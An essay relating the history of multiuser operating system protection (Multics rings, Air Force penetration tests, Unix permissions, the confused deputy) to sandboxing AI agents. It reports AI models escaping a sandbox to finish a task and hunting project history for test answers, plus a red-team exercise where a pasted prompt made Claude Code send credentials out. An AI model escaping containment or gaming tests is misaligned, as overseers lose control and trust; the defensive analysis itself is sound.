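# What the history of multiuser operating system protection teaches about containing untrusted AI

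## What problem did shared computers pose, and why compare AI agents with it?

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Protection controls which programs may read, change or use what. Engineers began working on it seriously in the 1960s, when people with no particular reason to trust one another started using the same machine at the same time. Developers now rely on descendants of those early protection mechanisms to contain AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services, and nobody can be sure in advance what it will do. Containment means limiting what a program or agent can reach and change, whatever it tries to do. Operating system designers have spent some sixty years trying to contain people and ordinary programs, often failing, and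 it is an open question how much of what they learned applies to agents.

### Strangers on one machine

In the early 1960s most large computers ran jobs in batches. A programmer handed in a program, waited for the printout, found the mistake and handed the program in again. Time-sharing removed the wait by switching the processor among several people's jobs so rapidly that each person, sitting at a typewriter-like console, seemed to have the whole machine. The demand came first from professional programmers fed up with debugging by batch, according to *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, one of six 1965 papers in which the designers of Multics set out their plans.

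Multics was planned as a "computer utility". Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen recall in *Multics* that serious planning began in 1964, after MIT had built an earlier time-sharing system, CTSS. The designers wanted Multics to run day and night, like telephone and power systems, and to serve a few hundred people at once, some of them perhaps 200 miles from the computer. In *Thirty Years Later*, a look back at their own security tests of Multics, Karger and Schell point out that the system's users might well have conflicting interests and so need protection from each other.

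The Multics designers wanted people to build on each other's programs and data, and thought this more valuable than sharing the processor. Complete isolation would have been easier, but Saltzer and Schroeder observe in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that if a system only isolates its users, each of them might as well have a private computer. Multics users therefore had to be able to keep one file private, let a colleague read another, and prevent anyone else from changing either. Ten years later, Saltzer and Schroeder could name only a few complete examples of such controlled sharing.

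The designers of Multics did not expect the users sharing a machine to be very hostile to one another. In *Structure of the Multics Supervisor*, Vyssotsky, Corbató and Graham (1965) promised almost certain protection against accidental breaches of privacy and excellent protection against deliberate but "unmalicious" snooping. They said Multics did not guard against sustained, intelligent espionage and was not meant to.

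The US Air Force wanted people with Top Secret clearance and people with no clearance to use the same machine, partly because the alternatives (separate computers, or clearing everybody to the highest level) were expensive. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that the technology for this did not exist. Earlier defenses protected the computer and its users from outsiders, but the panel's "malicious user" had a legitimate account and the right to write and run programs. Commercial systems had little to stop such a person, since their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to catch accidents. The panel knew of no case in which a "tiger team", a group that attacks a system to test it, had failed. It also warned that if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

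Much of this concerns people, but Lampson's *Protection* (1971) extends the reasoning to programs, which include AI agents. Lampson wrote that protection began as a way to keep one user's malice or error from harming others, whether by destroying their data, reading it without permission or using up the machine's resources. He added that all of these reasons hold just as strongly if "user" is replaced with "program".

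### Who may do what to which

A process is the execution of a program, which is a pattern of bits in storage. Vyssotsky and colleagues insisted on this distinction for time-sharing systems, where a signal from a timer, for example, interrupts the execution and not the stored bits. Each process has an address space, the range of memory addresses it can use.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the simplest way to keep address spaces apart. A hardware register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound 10,000, the process can use the 10,000 locations that start at 40,000, and the hardware blocks an attempt to read location 52,000. This would be worthless if any program could load new numbers into the register, so the processor also has a privileged-state bit, and only a program that runs with the bit on can change the register. That program is the supervisor, or in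 later usage the kernel: the privileged core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces access rules. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that hands control to the kernel at the same moment, at an entry point the kernel's designers have chosen. (Multics went beyond two levels, to a set of nested ones called protection rings.)

Memory is not the only thing that needs protecting. In the general scheme, anything that can act is a subject, anything it can act on is an object, and both are set out in a table called the access matrix. Here is a small invented example with two users, a program and three files.

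| | Ann's letters | Ben's accounts | Price list | Invoice program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | read, write | none | read | run |
| Ben | none | read, write | read, write | run |
| Invoice program | none | read | read | none |

The invoice program has both a row and a column in the matrix, because it acts on files and people act on it. Its row creates a problem because it lets the program read Ben's accounts. Ann cannot open them herself, but she can run the program, and what she learns depends on how carefully somebody wrote it. The matrix also does not control what the program does with Ben's figures after reading them, which is the confinement problem.

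Entries also change, because in Lampson's version a file's "owner" can give others access to it. Ann's current row therefore doesn't show whether she will ever read Ben's accounts. That also depends on whether she could change the entry and, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, whether she could change the rule about who may change it, and so on for each higher rule.

### The reference monitor and the eight principles

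A matrix enforces nothing by itself. Anderson's panel gave the name reference monitor to the idea of a mechanism that checks every access by every program against the list of what it may do, and set three conditions for it:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
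3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The panel applied the conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory with a bounds register, much as described above. But the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, which breaks the second condition. The supervisor itself could not count as the reference monitor, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to meet the third condition. The panel considered a series of successful break-ins sufficient evidence that the system was not safe from tampering. It made a similar criticism of every other commercial system.

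Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which came three years later, are less strict and broader. They grew out of Multics, from which Saltzer had drawn five principles in 1974, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012).

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Normal use will not expose a flaw that lets the wrong person in, so somebody has to find it by inspection.
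- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access and grant exceptions. A mistake then tends to lock somebody out, and people notice that quickly.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running.
- Open design: depend on secret keys, never on a secret design, so that outsiders can review the mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
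- Least privilege: give every program and user only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error.
- Least common mechanism: minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on, since information may leak through any of it.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, because no method existed for building a large system without flaws. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". That is awkward, because simplicity and complete mediation are roughly the third and second conditions of the reference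 monitor, respectively.

### An agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The request goes first to ordinary software, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls the harness. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either an answer for the programmer or a tool call, such as a command that runs the test. The harness has the command run, adds the output to the text and sends it all to the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer. The model never touches a file itself, and its output has no effect until the harness acts on it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that OpenAI's harness is not tied to a particular model.

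The commands usually run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can use. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, its sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project's workspace, and blocks network access by default. In the older vocabulary, each command runs as a process, and the sandbox fixes that process's row of the matrix.

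The Claude Code sandbox has a weakness under Anderson's second condition. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive planted text, or a tired user's click on "approve", can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox. By the panel's reasoning, this makes both the process and the user part of the security mechanism.

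Anthropic sorts the dangers into three sources. The first is user misuse, which ranges from deliberate harm to telling an agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. The second is model misbehavior, a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds nobody thought to block. The third is outside attackers, who may attack the software around the model in conventional ways or use prompt injection, text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction.

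In practice the three sources overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing an outside attacker sent a colleague a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the colleague pasted it. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one sent the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, following an instruction that came from a legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, by restricting which files the agent could read and where it could send data. Containment is attractive mainly because such limits work the same way whichever of the three sources is to blame.

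### What would count as a lesson

People who work on agents already borrow security principles from the 1970s. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) matches 11 attacks on agent products with the classic principles each one violated, including least privilege and complete mediation. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents, the first of which is least privilege. This version is more demanding than Saltzer and Schroeder's because an agent's permissions should shrink and grow with the task, whereas older practice often set them once.

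AI agents differ from both users and programs in ways that may matter a great deal, so ideas from operating systems may not work for agents even if we describe them in the same terms. A lesson carries over if the same cause produces the same failure in agents, or if the same remedy works on them.

One of Anthropic's own flaws meets both tests. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program read and applied a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder had written that complete mediation must cover startup. The check came too late, and the remedy was to run it first. Neither the cause nor the remedy had anything to do with language models. A resemblance alone would not meet the tests. A model trained to refuse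 forbidden requests somewhat resembles a guard at a door, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if it refused 99% of them, an attacker could still exploit the remaining 1%.

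## How did Multics separate its users, and how did testers get through?

Multics separated its users by dividing memory into segments, so that the processor could check every reference a program made, and by running programs in rings of decreasing privilege. Even the people who broke into it thought its design was better than that of any other commercial system. Yet two Air Force officers, working part-time, found ways to read and change almost anything on a running Multics, mostly through exceptions and oversights introduced after the designers had settled the main rules.

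### Segments and their descriptors

A base and a bound limit each process to one stretch of memory. Multics used many stretches, called segments, each with its own permissions and holding one program or one body of data. Files were segments too, so a program read a word from a file as it read any other memory, by giving a segment number and a position within the segment.

Schroeder and Saltzer, in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, explained in 1972 how the processor handled such an address. Each process had a table called the descriptor segment. Entry 12 in the table, the descriptor for segment 12, recorded where that segment began in memory and held three flags, for reading, writing and executing. The processor had to look up the descriptor anyway to find the segment, so checking the flags added almost no work. Two users could share a segment if each had a descriptor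 for it, and the flags in the two descriptors could differ. Users could not edit their own tables, because the descriptor for the table itself denied them access.

The flags came from an access control list, which listed who could use a segment and what each person could do with it. (In the access matrix, the list is one column, stored with the object.) When a process first asked for a segment, the supervisor looked for the user's name on the list and filled in the descriptor to match. The list was stored in the directory that contained the segment, and directories had lists of their own. In Karger and Schell's example, a user called Jones has no access to a segment but may modify its directory, so Jones can add the missing permission.

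### Eight rings

Flags alone would have given every program in a process the same powers. But the supervisor's procedures were segments in each user's memory, and the user's process executed them. The process's powers therefore had to change when it passed from the user's code to the supervisor's, and change back afterwards.

In Multics, a process's privilege changed with its ring number. Protection rings are nested levels of privilege. A process in ring 4 may do everything it may do in ring 5, and so on down to ring 0, where it may do the most. The original design had 64 rings, which the designers cut to eight in 1971. Schroeder and Saltzer describe how Multics used them.

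| Ring | What ran there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The core of the supervisor: access control, input and output, sharing out memory and processors |
| 1 | The rest of the supervisor, such as accounting |
| 2 and 3 | Services that users built for one another, such as a program that logs each request to a sensitive database |
| 4 | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Programs that the user did not trust, because they were borrowed or untested |
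| 6 and 7 | Programs with no direct access to the supervisor, such as a student's exercise under a grading program |

Ring 5 is the nearest thing in Multics to the sandboxes in which developers now run an agent's commands.

Each descriptor held three ring numbers as well as the flags. One supervisor segment had the numbers 0, 0 and 5. Only a process in ring 0 could write to it or execute it freely. A process in rings 1 to 5 could enter it only at a gate, one of a few approved entry points at the start of the segment. A process in ring 6 or 7 could not enter it.

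Nested rings protect ring 3 from ring 4 but not the reverse, so they can't protect two programs that distrust each other from one another. Schroeder and Saltzer accepted this limit because nested rings were easy to understand and cheap to build into hardware.

### One call into ring 0

Suppose Ann's program, in ring 4, wants the supervisor to look up the size of a file and write the answer at a place the program chooses. On a processor with hardware rings, the call goes like this:

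1. The program makes a list of arguments. These are pointers, one to the file's name and one to the place for the answer. It puts the address of the list in a register. The register also holds a ring number, which the processor never lets fall below the ring the program is running in, here 4.
2. The program calls a supervisor segment. The processor reads that segment's descriptor and checks that ring 4 may use its gates and that the call is aimed at one of them. If either check fails, the call does not go through.
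3. The processor switches to ring 0. It also works out from the new ring number which stack (the scratch space for procedure calls) to use, so the supervisor does not depend on anything Ann's program supplies.
4. The supervisor writes the answer through Ann's pointer. This is the dangerous moment, because ring 0 can write in places that Ann cannot, and she may have pointed it at, say, the record of her own identity. The processor therefore checks the write as if it came from a less privileged ring. It takes the highest of four numbers: the current ring, the ring number in the register, the ring number in the pointer, and the highest ring that could have altered the pointer. Here the result is at least 4, so the write fails unless Ann's program could have made it itself.
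5. The supervisor returns. The ring number for the return comes from a register that cannot hold less than 4, so Ann's program does not wake up in ring 0.

The last of the four numbers in step 4 is necessary because Ann's program could write a 0 into the pointer's own ring number, but could not hide that the pointer was in memory that ring 4 can write to.

Multics first ran on the Honeywell 645, which had only the usual two modes, so the supervisor imitated rings in software. It kept a separate descriptor segment for each ring, switched between them at every crossing, and ran a routine called the argument validator to do the work of step 4. Crossings were slow, so programmers avoided them. Schroeder and Saltzer report that the first version used just two rings for the supervisor and one for users, and that for a time the supervisor used only one. Code that didn't need to be in ring 0 also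 ended up there. Only two small functions in the package that ran the typewriter terminals needed protection, but the whole package was in ring 0, including character code conversion.

### The Air Force evaluation

The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted to handle Secret and Top Secret work on one machine, and Multics was the candidate. When the Air Force proposed a project to strengthen its security, Honeywell, which by then owned Multics, at first declined because it thought the system was secure enough. Karger and Schell set out to find evidence that it wasn't. They were therefore not neutral, but a working attack is strong evidence of a flaw regardless of the testers' motives.

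The testers spent less than half of one person's working time on the project and aimed to find just one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They tried to work under the same conditions as a real spy, so each attack had to extract or change sensitive data without the staff noticing. They promised to do no real harm, used no privileged accounts on the system they were attacking, and bought computer time as other customers did. MIT let any user read the source code. The testers perfected their attacks on a second Multics, at an Air Force center in Rome, New York, before trying them at MIT. They estimated that the attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, and needed the skills of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer.

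To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter. It ran in the background at MIT and once a minute tried something the processor should refuse, such as writing to a segment without permission. Over a year it ran for 1,100 hours and made about 69,000 attempts, using 22 different tests. Karger and Schell were looking for parts that failed at random and found none, but they did find a design error in the processor. One instruction made the processor execute another instruction stored elsewhere. If the pieces lay in exactly the right positions across three segments, the processor skipped the permission check on the third. This broke the most basic rule of Multics, that the hardware checks every reference. Honeywell told them informally that its engineers had introduced the error in a modification to MIT's machine and had then made the same modification everywhere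 else.

### Three flaws in the software

The argument validator had to check that a user could write to the location a pointer led to. Before checking the list of pointers, it copied the list into ring 0 so that a program on another processor couldn't change it after the check. But the 645 also allowed pointers that changed each time the processor followed them. Such a pointer could lead to a harmless location when the validator followed it, then to one that only ring 0 could write to when the ring 0 program followed it again. Programmers now call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. MIT had independently fixed this instance in February 1973 by rejecting such pointers, but Karger and Schell thought this did not solve the general problem.

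Another flaw came from an attempt to speed up fault handling. When a program caused a fault, such as dividing by zero, a routine called the signaller reported the fault back to it. The signaller used a privileged instruction, and by convention privileged code ran only in ring 0, so every fault required slow ring crossings. The designers therefore moved the signaller into the user's ring and let it keep its privileges. They considered this safe because a user could enter it only at its first word, where a few instructions checked the request. But those instructions had been written for ring 0, where a caller might make a mistake but would not attack. If the request was bad, they jumped to a routine that shut the system down, and they located that routine through a register the caller could set. A user could therefore make a bad request on purpose and choose where the processor jumped while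 it still had the signaller's privileges. A special audit of privileged code in the user ring had been proposed but was never carried out.

The third flaw was an assumption left over from an earlier design. Multics had at first locked one register so that it always pointed to the user's stack, and supervisor code relied on that register to find a safe place to store data. After the system was in use, the designers realized that the lock made some programming languages extremely hard to implement, so they removed it. They started to audit ring 0 for code that depended on the lock but never finished, and they left most of the few cases they found unrepaired until much later. Karger and Schell correctly guessed that the audit had missed something. The signaller's entry code saved its registers on the stack before shutting the system down, so a user who had pointed the stack register elsewhere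 could make the code write there instead.

The testers found the self-altering pointer in about an hour and each of the other two flaws in about half an hour. Turning the flaws into convenient tools took much longer. With those tools, they could change the supposedly unforgeable record of a user's identity and become the system administrator, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They reset the dates that staff checked for signs of tampering, and planted a trap door. They also copied the password file, mainly for completeness, since anyone who could read it could already read nearly everything else. When one early attempt crashed the machine, the staff blamed a disk error.

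The signaller and the unlocked register show how a sound design can fail through its exceptions. Each exception had a sensible reason (speed for one, convenience for the other), but was safe only as long as no other code relied on the rule it broke. Karger and Schell remark that the two decisions behind the signaller flaw looked unrelated, so the people building the system were unlikely to notice the problem. Claude Code's ability to run some commands outside its sandbox is also an exception.

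### Design or implementation?

Multics developers Saltzer, Janson and Hunt (1974) observed in *Some Multics Security Holes Which Were Closed by 6180 Hardware* that no security problem so far had required a change to the overall design. A month later, MIT (1974) circulated a list of unrepaired holes and attributed them to "relatively simple implementation goofs" and local design mistakes. That is a fair description of the individual holes, and Karger and Schell say much the same about their own findings. But the list was in its sixth revision, and a system that keeps producing simple goofs has a problem even if each one is easy to fix.

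The amount of code in ring 0 was arguably a design fault as well. Van Vleck, in *B2 Security Evaluation*, puts it at about 44,000 lines in 1974, with another 10,000 in trusted processes outside the ring. The designers had put some code in ring 0 purely for efficiency. Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* ends with several known weaknesses. By Van Vleck's account, one was that the security code was mixed with so much other code that nobody could feasibly verify it. Multics therefore failed the third of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to analyze completely. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics, with some improvements, would be adequate for a "benign" environment in which every user had at least a Secret clearance. Anything more open would need a small new kernel. The Air Force started a project to build one but halted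 it in 1976.

The next machine, the Honeywell 6180, had hardware rings, and the attacks described above did not work on it. The 645's lack of ring hardware does not explain all the problems found in 1974, though the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) traces them all directly to it. The bypass that the subverter found was a mistake in the ordinary permission check, which the 645 did have in hardware. The 6180 soon turned out to have flaws of its own. The first time an Air Force analyst logged in to one, a subverter test crashed it. On some segments, the programmers had not set the limit that confines callers to the gates, so a user could jump to any instruction in those segments.

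A worse flaw came from the conversion itself. The 645 had kept a descriptor segment for each ring, and the 6180 merged them into one. As a result, a highly privileged set of gates for system administrators had two segment numbers in the same table. The access control list blocked unauthorized users who requested the gates in the normal way, but they could get in by using the other number. The duplicate had done no harm on the 645, where it was valid only in ring 0. Karger and Schell needed less than five hours to find, confirm and exploit the flaw. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by making an unauthorized message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, and Honeywell took until the following March to work out the cause.

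Ring hardware did not eliminate check-then-use flaws either. In an audit that began in 1973, MIT researchers found at least eight in the supervisor that an attacker could exploit. Olin Sibert, who later helped evaluate Multics for the government, explains why in Van Vleck's history. The hardware can check that the user is allowed to access a piece of data, but the user can still change the data after the supervisor has inspected it. To prevent this, the supervisor has to copy the data first, then check and use only the copy. Sibert adds that software that has to copy the arguments anyway could check the ring at the same time, so the elaborate mechanism in step 4 achieved less than its designers had hoped.

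### The 1985 rating

Honeywell strengthened Multics after the evaluation, mainly by adding labels and rules for data at different levels of secrecy. In December 1982 the National Security Agency's computer security center began to assess it against new government criteria known as the Orange Book. The target for Multics was B2, the third highest of seven classes that ran from D up to A1. Many people expected it to pass easily, because B2 had been written with Multics in mind.

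Another attempt to break in, part of the assessment, ran from February to July 1984. The team spent about eight week-long meetings reading printed code and arguing about what might be wrong with it. They listed 106 hypothetical flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Attackers could not have exploited about three quarters of the confirmed flaws, but five of the others let an ordinary user take over the whole system. Sibert had been confident that the team would find nothing serious. He wrote a working attack the evening after the first day's discussion and demonstrated it to the team the next day.

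Again, none of the five flaws lay in the design. In one, a supervisor routine took a ring number from the user and checked that the user was not claiming too much privilege. It then used the number as a position in a table without checking the table's length, so a user could supply a large number and overwrite whatever lay beyond the end.

The National Computer Security Center gave Multics a B2 rating in September 1985, on the condition that sites install a set of critical fixes and configure the system in the most secure way its manual described. The center called systems of this class only "relatively resistant to penetration". Marv Schaefer, one of the center's senior staff, told Van Vleck that they had expected more than one attack to succeed against a B2 Multics. Sibert recalls that the evaluators also relied on promises of further testing and documentation, which never came because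 the product was canceled.

By 1984 Multics had been through the Air Force's attacks, MIT's audit, a new processor and about ten years of repairs. If the last team had been a little less skilled, or had stopped after a month, it might have reported that it could not get in, and the five flaws would still have been there. Anderson's panel had warned against trusting such a result. Testing is even less likely to find a trap door that responds only to a secret key, because testers have no reason to enter that key. Similarly, if an AI agent does not escape from its sandbox during a test, the sandbox may still have flaws.

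### Has security got worse since?

In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell argued that Multics had been more secure than the systems that replaced it. Their best example was the buffer overflow, then one of the most common ways to break into a computer. It happens when a program copies data into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, often the address the program is about to return to. An attacker who controls the excess can make the program run code they have chosen. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems, and they gave two kinds of reasons for this.

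Buffer overflows were rare in Multics, though still possible, partly because of its programming language. Most of Multics was written in PL/I, in which every string of characters has a stated maximum length and the compiled program cuts off whatever does not fit. In C, the language of Unix, a string ends at the first zero byte, and the programmer has to remember to check that it fits. The other protections came from the hardware. Multics marked data as non-executable, so an attacker could not run instructions smuggled in as data. An address past the end of a segment caused a fault instead of spilling into the next segment. The stack grew upwards in memory, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of the return address. The 1984 team did find a closely related flaw, an unchecked table position.

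Karger and Schell also compared the size of ring 0 with that of SELinux, an addition to the Linux kernel that enforces access rules set by an administrator. In 1973 the code and fixed data of ring 0 took up about 628 kilobytes, which people then thought very large. SELinux and its example rules took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. Karger and Schell admitted that the figures were inexact. The comparison also counts program code and a table of rules together, though a table too complex for anyone to understand is also a danger.

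They concluded from this that security had "gotten worse, not better". They had judged even an improved Multics fit only for a closed community of cleared users, but people were now connecting weaker systems to the Internet.

This was hard to dispute as a description of ordinary products in 2002, but much of it is now out of date. From about 2004, PC processors and operating systems widely adopted non-executable memory. Systems also began to place programs at random addresses, which makes an overflow harder to exploit. Linux has accepted kernel code in Rust since 2022, and Rust is stricter about lengths than PL/I was. Karger and Schell also complained that, while Honeywell shipped strong access rules to every Multics customer, other manufacturers sold them as an optional extra, so most application developers ignored them. Android phones, however, have enforced SELinux rules by default for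 more than a decade.

Kernels, however, have grown. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, and although any one computer uses only a fraction of them, nobody could analyze even that fraction completely in the sense Anderson's panel meant. In a page last revised in November 2025, Van Vleck still finds that common operating systems lack rigorous security design and are constantly attacked and patched.

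It is also hard to compare the records fairly. Multics ran at a small number of sites, in locked rooms, with trained operators, and its designers knew of no public examples of hostile break-ins. The B2 evaluation left out Multics's Internet software. Many more people now look for flaws in Linux and Windows than ever looked for them in Multics, and they can do so in private, without the risk of crashing someone else's mainframe. This must account for some of the difference in published flaws. Defenses against particular kinds of mistake have clearly improved, but Karger and Schell's complaint about whether anyone can verify the privileged core of an ordinary computer still stands.

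They blamed vendors who said customers would not pay for security, and noted that customers said nobody had offered it to them. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, thinks hardware economics mattered more. By the time Multics went on sale in 1973, departments were starting to buy their own small computers, and Multics could not run on them because it depended on segments and rings, which cheaper machines lacked. Shapiro adds that it need not have depended on them. Later research systems reached comparable security with two levels of privilege and ordinary paged memory, by splitting the software into many small processes and protecting each from the others.

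## Why did Unix settle for simpler permissions, and whose authority does a program use?

After Bell Laboratories left the Multics project in 1969, Ken Thompson wrote the first version of Unix there for a little-used computer that was too small to run Multics. By 1974 Unix ran on hardware costing as little as $40,000 and occupied 42 kilobytes of memory, about a fifteenth as much as ring 0 of Multics alone. In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, Ritchie and Thompson attribute its success largely to the lack of predefined objectives. They had wanted a comfortable machine to program on, and nobody had imposed requirements on them. The permissions they chose were easy to learn and took little computation to check. Like Multics, Unix let a program use the rights of the person running it, but it had nothing like ring 5 for programs that the person did not trust.

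### Permission bits and the super-user

In 1974 each Unix file carried its owner's user number and seven protection bits. Six of the bits set read, write and execute permissions for the owner and for everyone else. By the time of Ritchie's *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), Unix had added groups of users, which brought the number of these permission bits to nine. They are still the basis of permissions on Unix and Linux.

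Suppose Ann owns a price list that belongs to the group "sales". The owner's bits allow reading and writing, the group's bits allow reading, and the bits for everyone else allow nothing. When a process tries to open the file, the kernel first compares the process's user number with the owner's. If they match, only the owner's bits count. If they don't, but the process belongs to the sales group, the group's bits count. Now Ann wants to show the list to Ben, who is not in sales. On Multics she would add Ben's name to the access control list. On Unix she needs a group that contains Ben and nobody who shouldn't see the list, or she has to let everyone read the file.

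One user, the super-user (now usually called root), is exempt from these checks. Root can read any file, change any file's owner and permissions, and make privileged requests to the kernel. Ritchie called the very idea of a super-user a theoretical, and usually practical, "blemish" on any protection scheme.

The seventh bit of 1974, the set-user-ID bit, lets one user lend rights to another through a program. Ritchie's example is a game that keeps a file of its players' scores. Players must be able to update the file by playing, but not by editing it. Each process has a real user number, which identifies the person who started it, and an effective user number, which the kernel checks. The two numbers are normally the same. If the game's set-user-ID bit is on, the effective number becomes the game owner's number while the game runs, so the game can write to the score file but the player's other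 programs can't. Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on the mechanism in July 1973, according to the Unix history archive TUHS, and received it in January 1979.

The simplicity had advantages. Any user could set up a program like the game without asking an administrator. Unix treated terminals, disks and other devices as files, so the same few bits protected them too. A scheme that people can learn quickly also fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of economy of mechanism and psychological acceptability.

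Unix did worse on least privilege. In 1974 only the super-user could create a directory, so the command ordinary users ran to make one belonged to the super-user and had its set-user-ID bit on. A mistake in that small program could have exposed every file on the machine. Ritchie admitted that Unix had not been developed with security realistically in mind, and that this alone guaranteed "a vast number of holes". By tradition, nearly all commands created files that everyone could read and change. Any user could halt the system by filling the disk, but this rarely caused trouble because Bell Laboratories had plenty of disk space and, as far as Ritchie knew, no malicious users.

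### Doors without keys

When a Unix program opens a file, it gives the kernel the file's name, and the kernel checks the process's effective user number. The program does not indicate which permission it is relying on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to go through. They use the term "ambient authority" for permission that a program has because of who runs it and does not have to name for each action. A text editor that Ann starts to write one letter can therefore delete all her photographs.

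In 1974 this was a small risk. Ritchie and Thompson's own installation had 72 users, who mostly developed programs or prepared documents. People there had written all the software, and anyone could read the source. A program written by the user or a close colleague was likely to do what the user wanted, apart from bugs. Jonathan Anderson's *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017) describes the danger that Unix guarded against as users attacking other users, including accidental damage by buggy software.

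People later began running large programs written by strangers, on data from other strangers. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) uses the web browser as its example. A browser has to interpret pages, scripts, images and video from many untrusted sources, and by default it has access to everything the user has. A flaw in its image decoder can give an attacker all of that access. Even a small Unix utility that only guesses a file's type needed security repairs in 2014, because it has to examine whatever file a user gives it.

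A user chooses an AI agent much as they would choose a browser, but nobody chooses or reads most of the commands it composes. If the agent runs under the user's account with no sandbox, each of those commands has all the user's rights.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Ambient authority causes a subtler problem when a program has rights from more than one source. The standard example is in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy calls it a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did.

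1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff changed the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records.
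4. A customer who had come to know the name BILL gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did and used that right on the customer's behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

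It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. The compiler could not refuse every file name in SYSX, because some people were entitled to put output there. It could check for BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the check whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong when the staff added the license for an unrelated purpose. Multics's signaller had failed similarly when its designers moved it to a ring where callers might be hostile.

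Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", using either its own license or the customer's rights. This would have stopped the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some rights had nothing to do with files. Similarly, a Unix set-user-ID program can find out who started it and check that person's rights, but its author has to remember to include the check. An early Unix mail command ran as the super-user so that it could deliver mail into directories that the recipients had closed to others. Ritchie reports that anyone could use it to mail themselves another person's private file, or to add a line to the password file and become super-user.

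### Naming and permitting in one step

Hardy traced the trouble to a split between two mechanisms. One told the compiler which file to write to, and the other gave it permission to write. An object capability combines the two in an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT from the start and use it to write statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that one to write the output. The compiler would never handle a file name, and the customer could not supply a capability for BILL because the customer would not have one.

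An access control list is a column of the access matrix and a program's capabilities are a row, but the two are not equivalent. Treating them as the same information stored differently is what Miller and colleagues call the "equivalence myth". Because the list is stored with the file, a program still needs a separate name to request the file, which again separates the name from the permission to use it.

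Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS in which programs reached everything, including directories, through capabilities. Its engineers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. By Hardy's account their systems were usually smaller than ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. (Hardy was describing the company's own product and gave no figures.)

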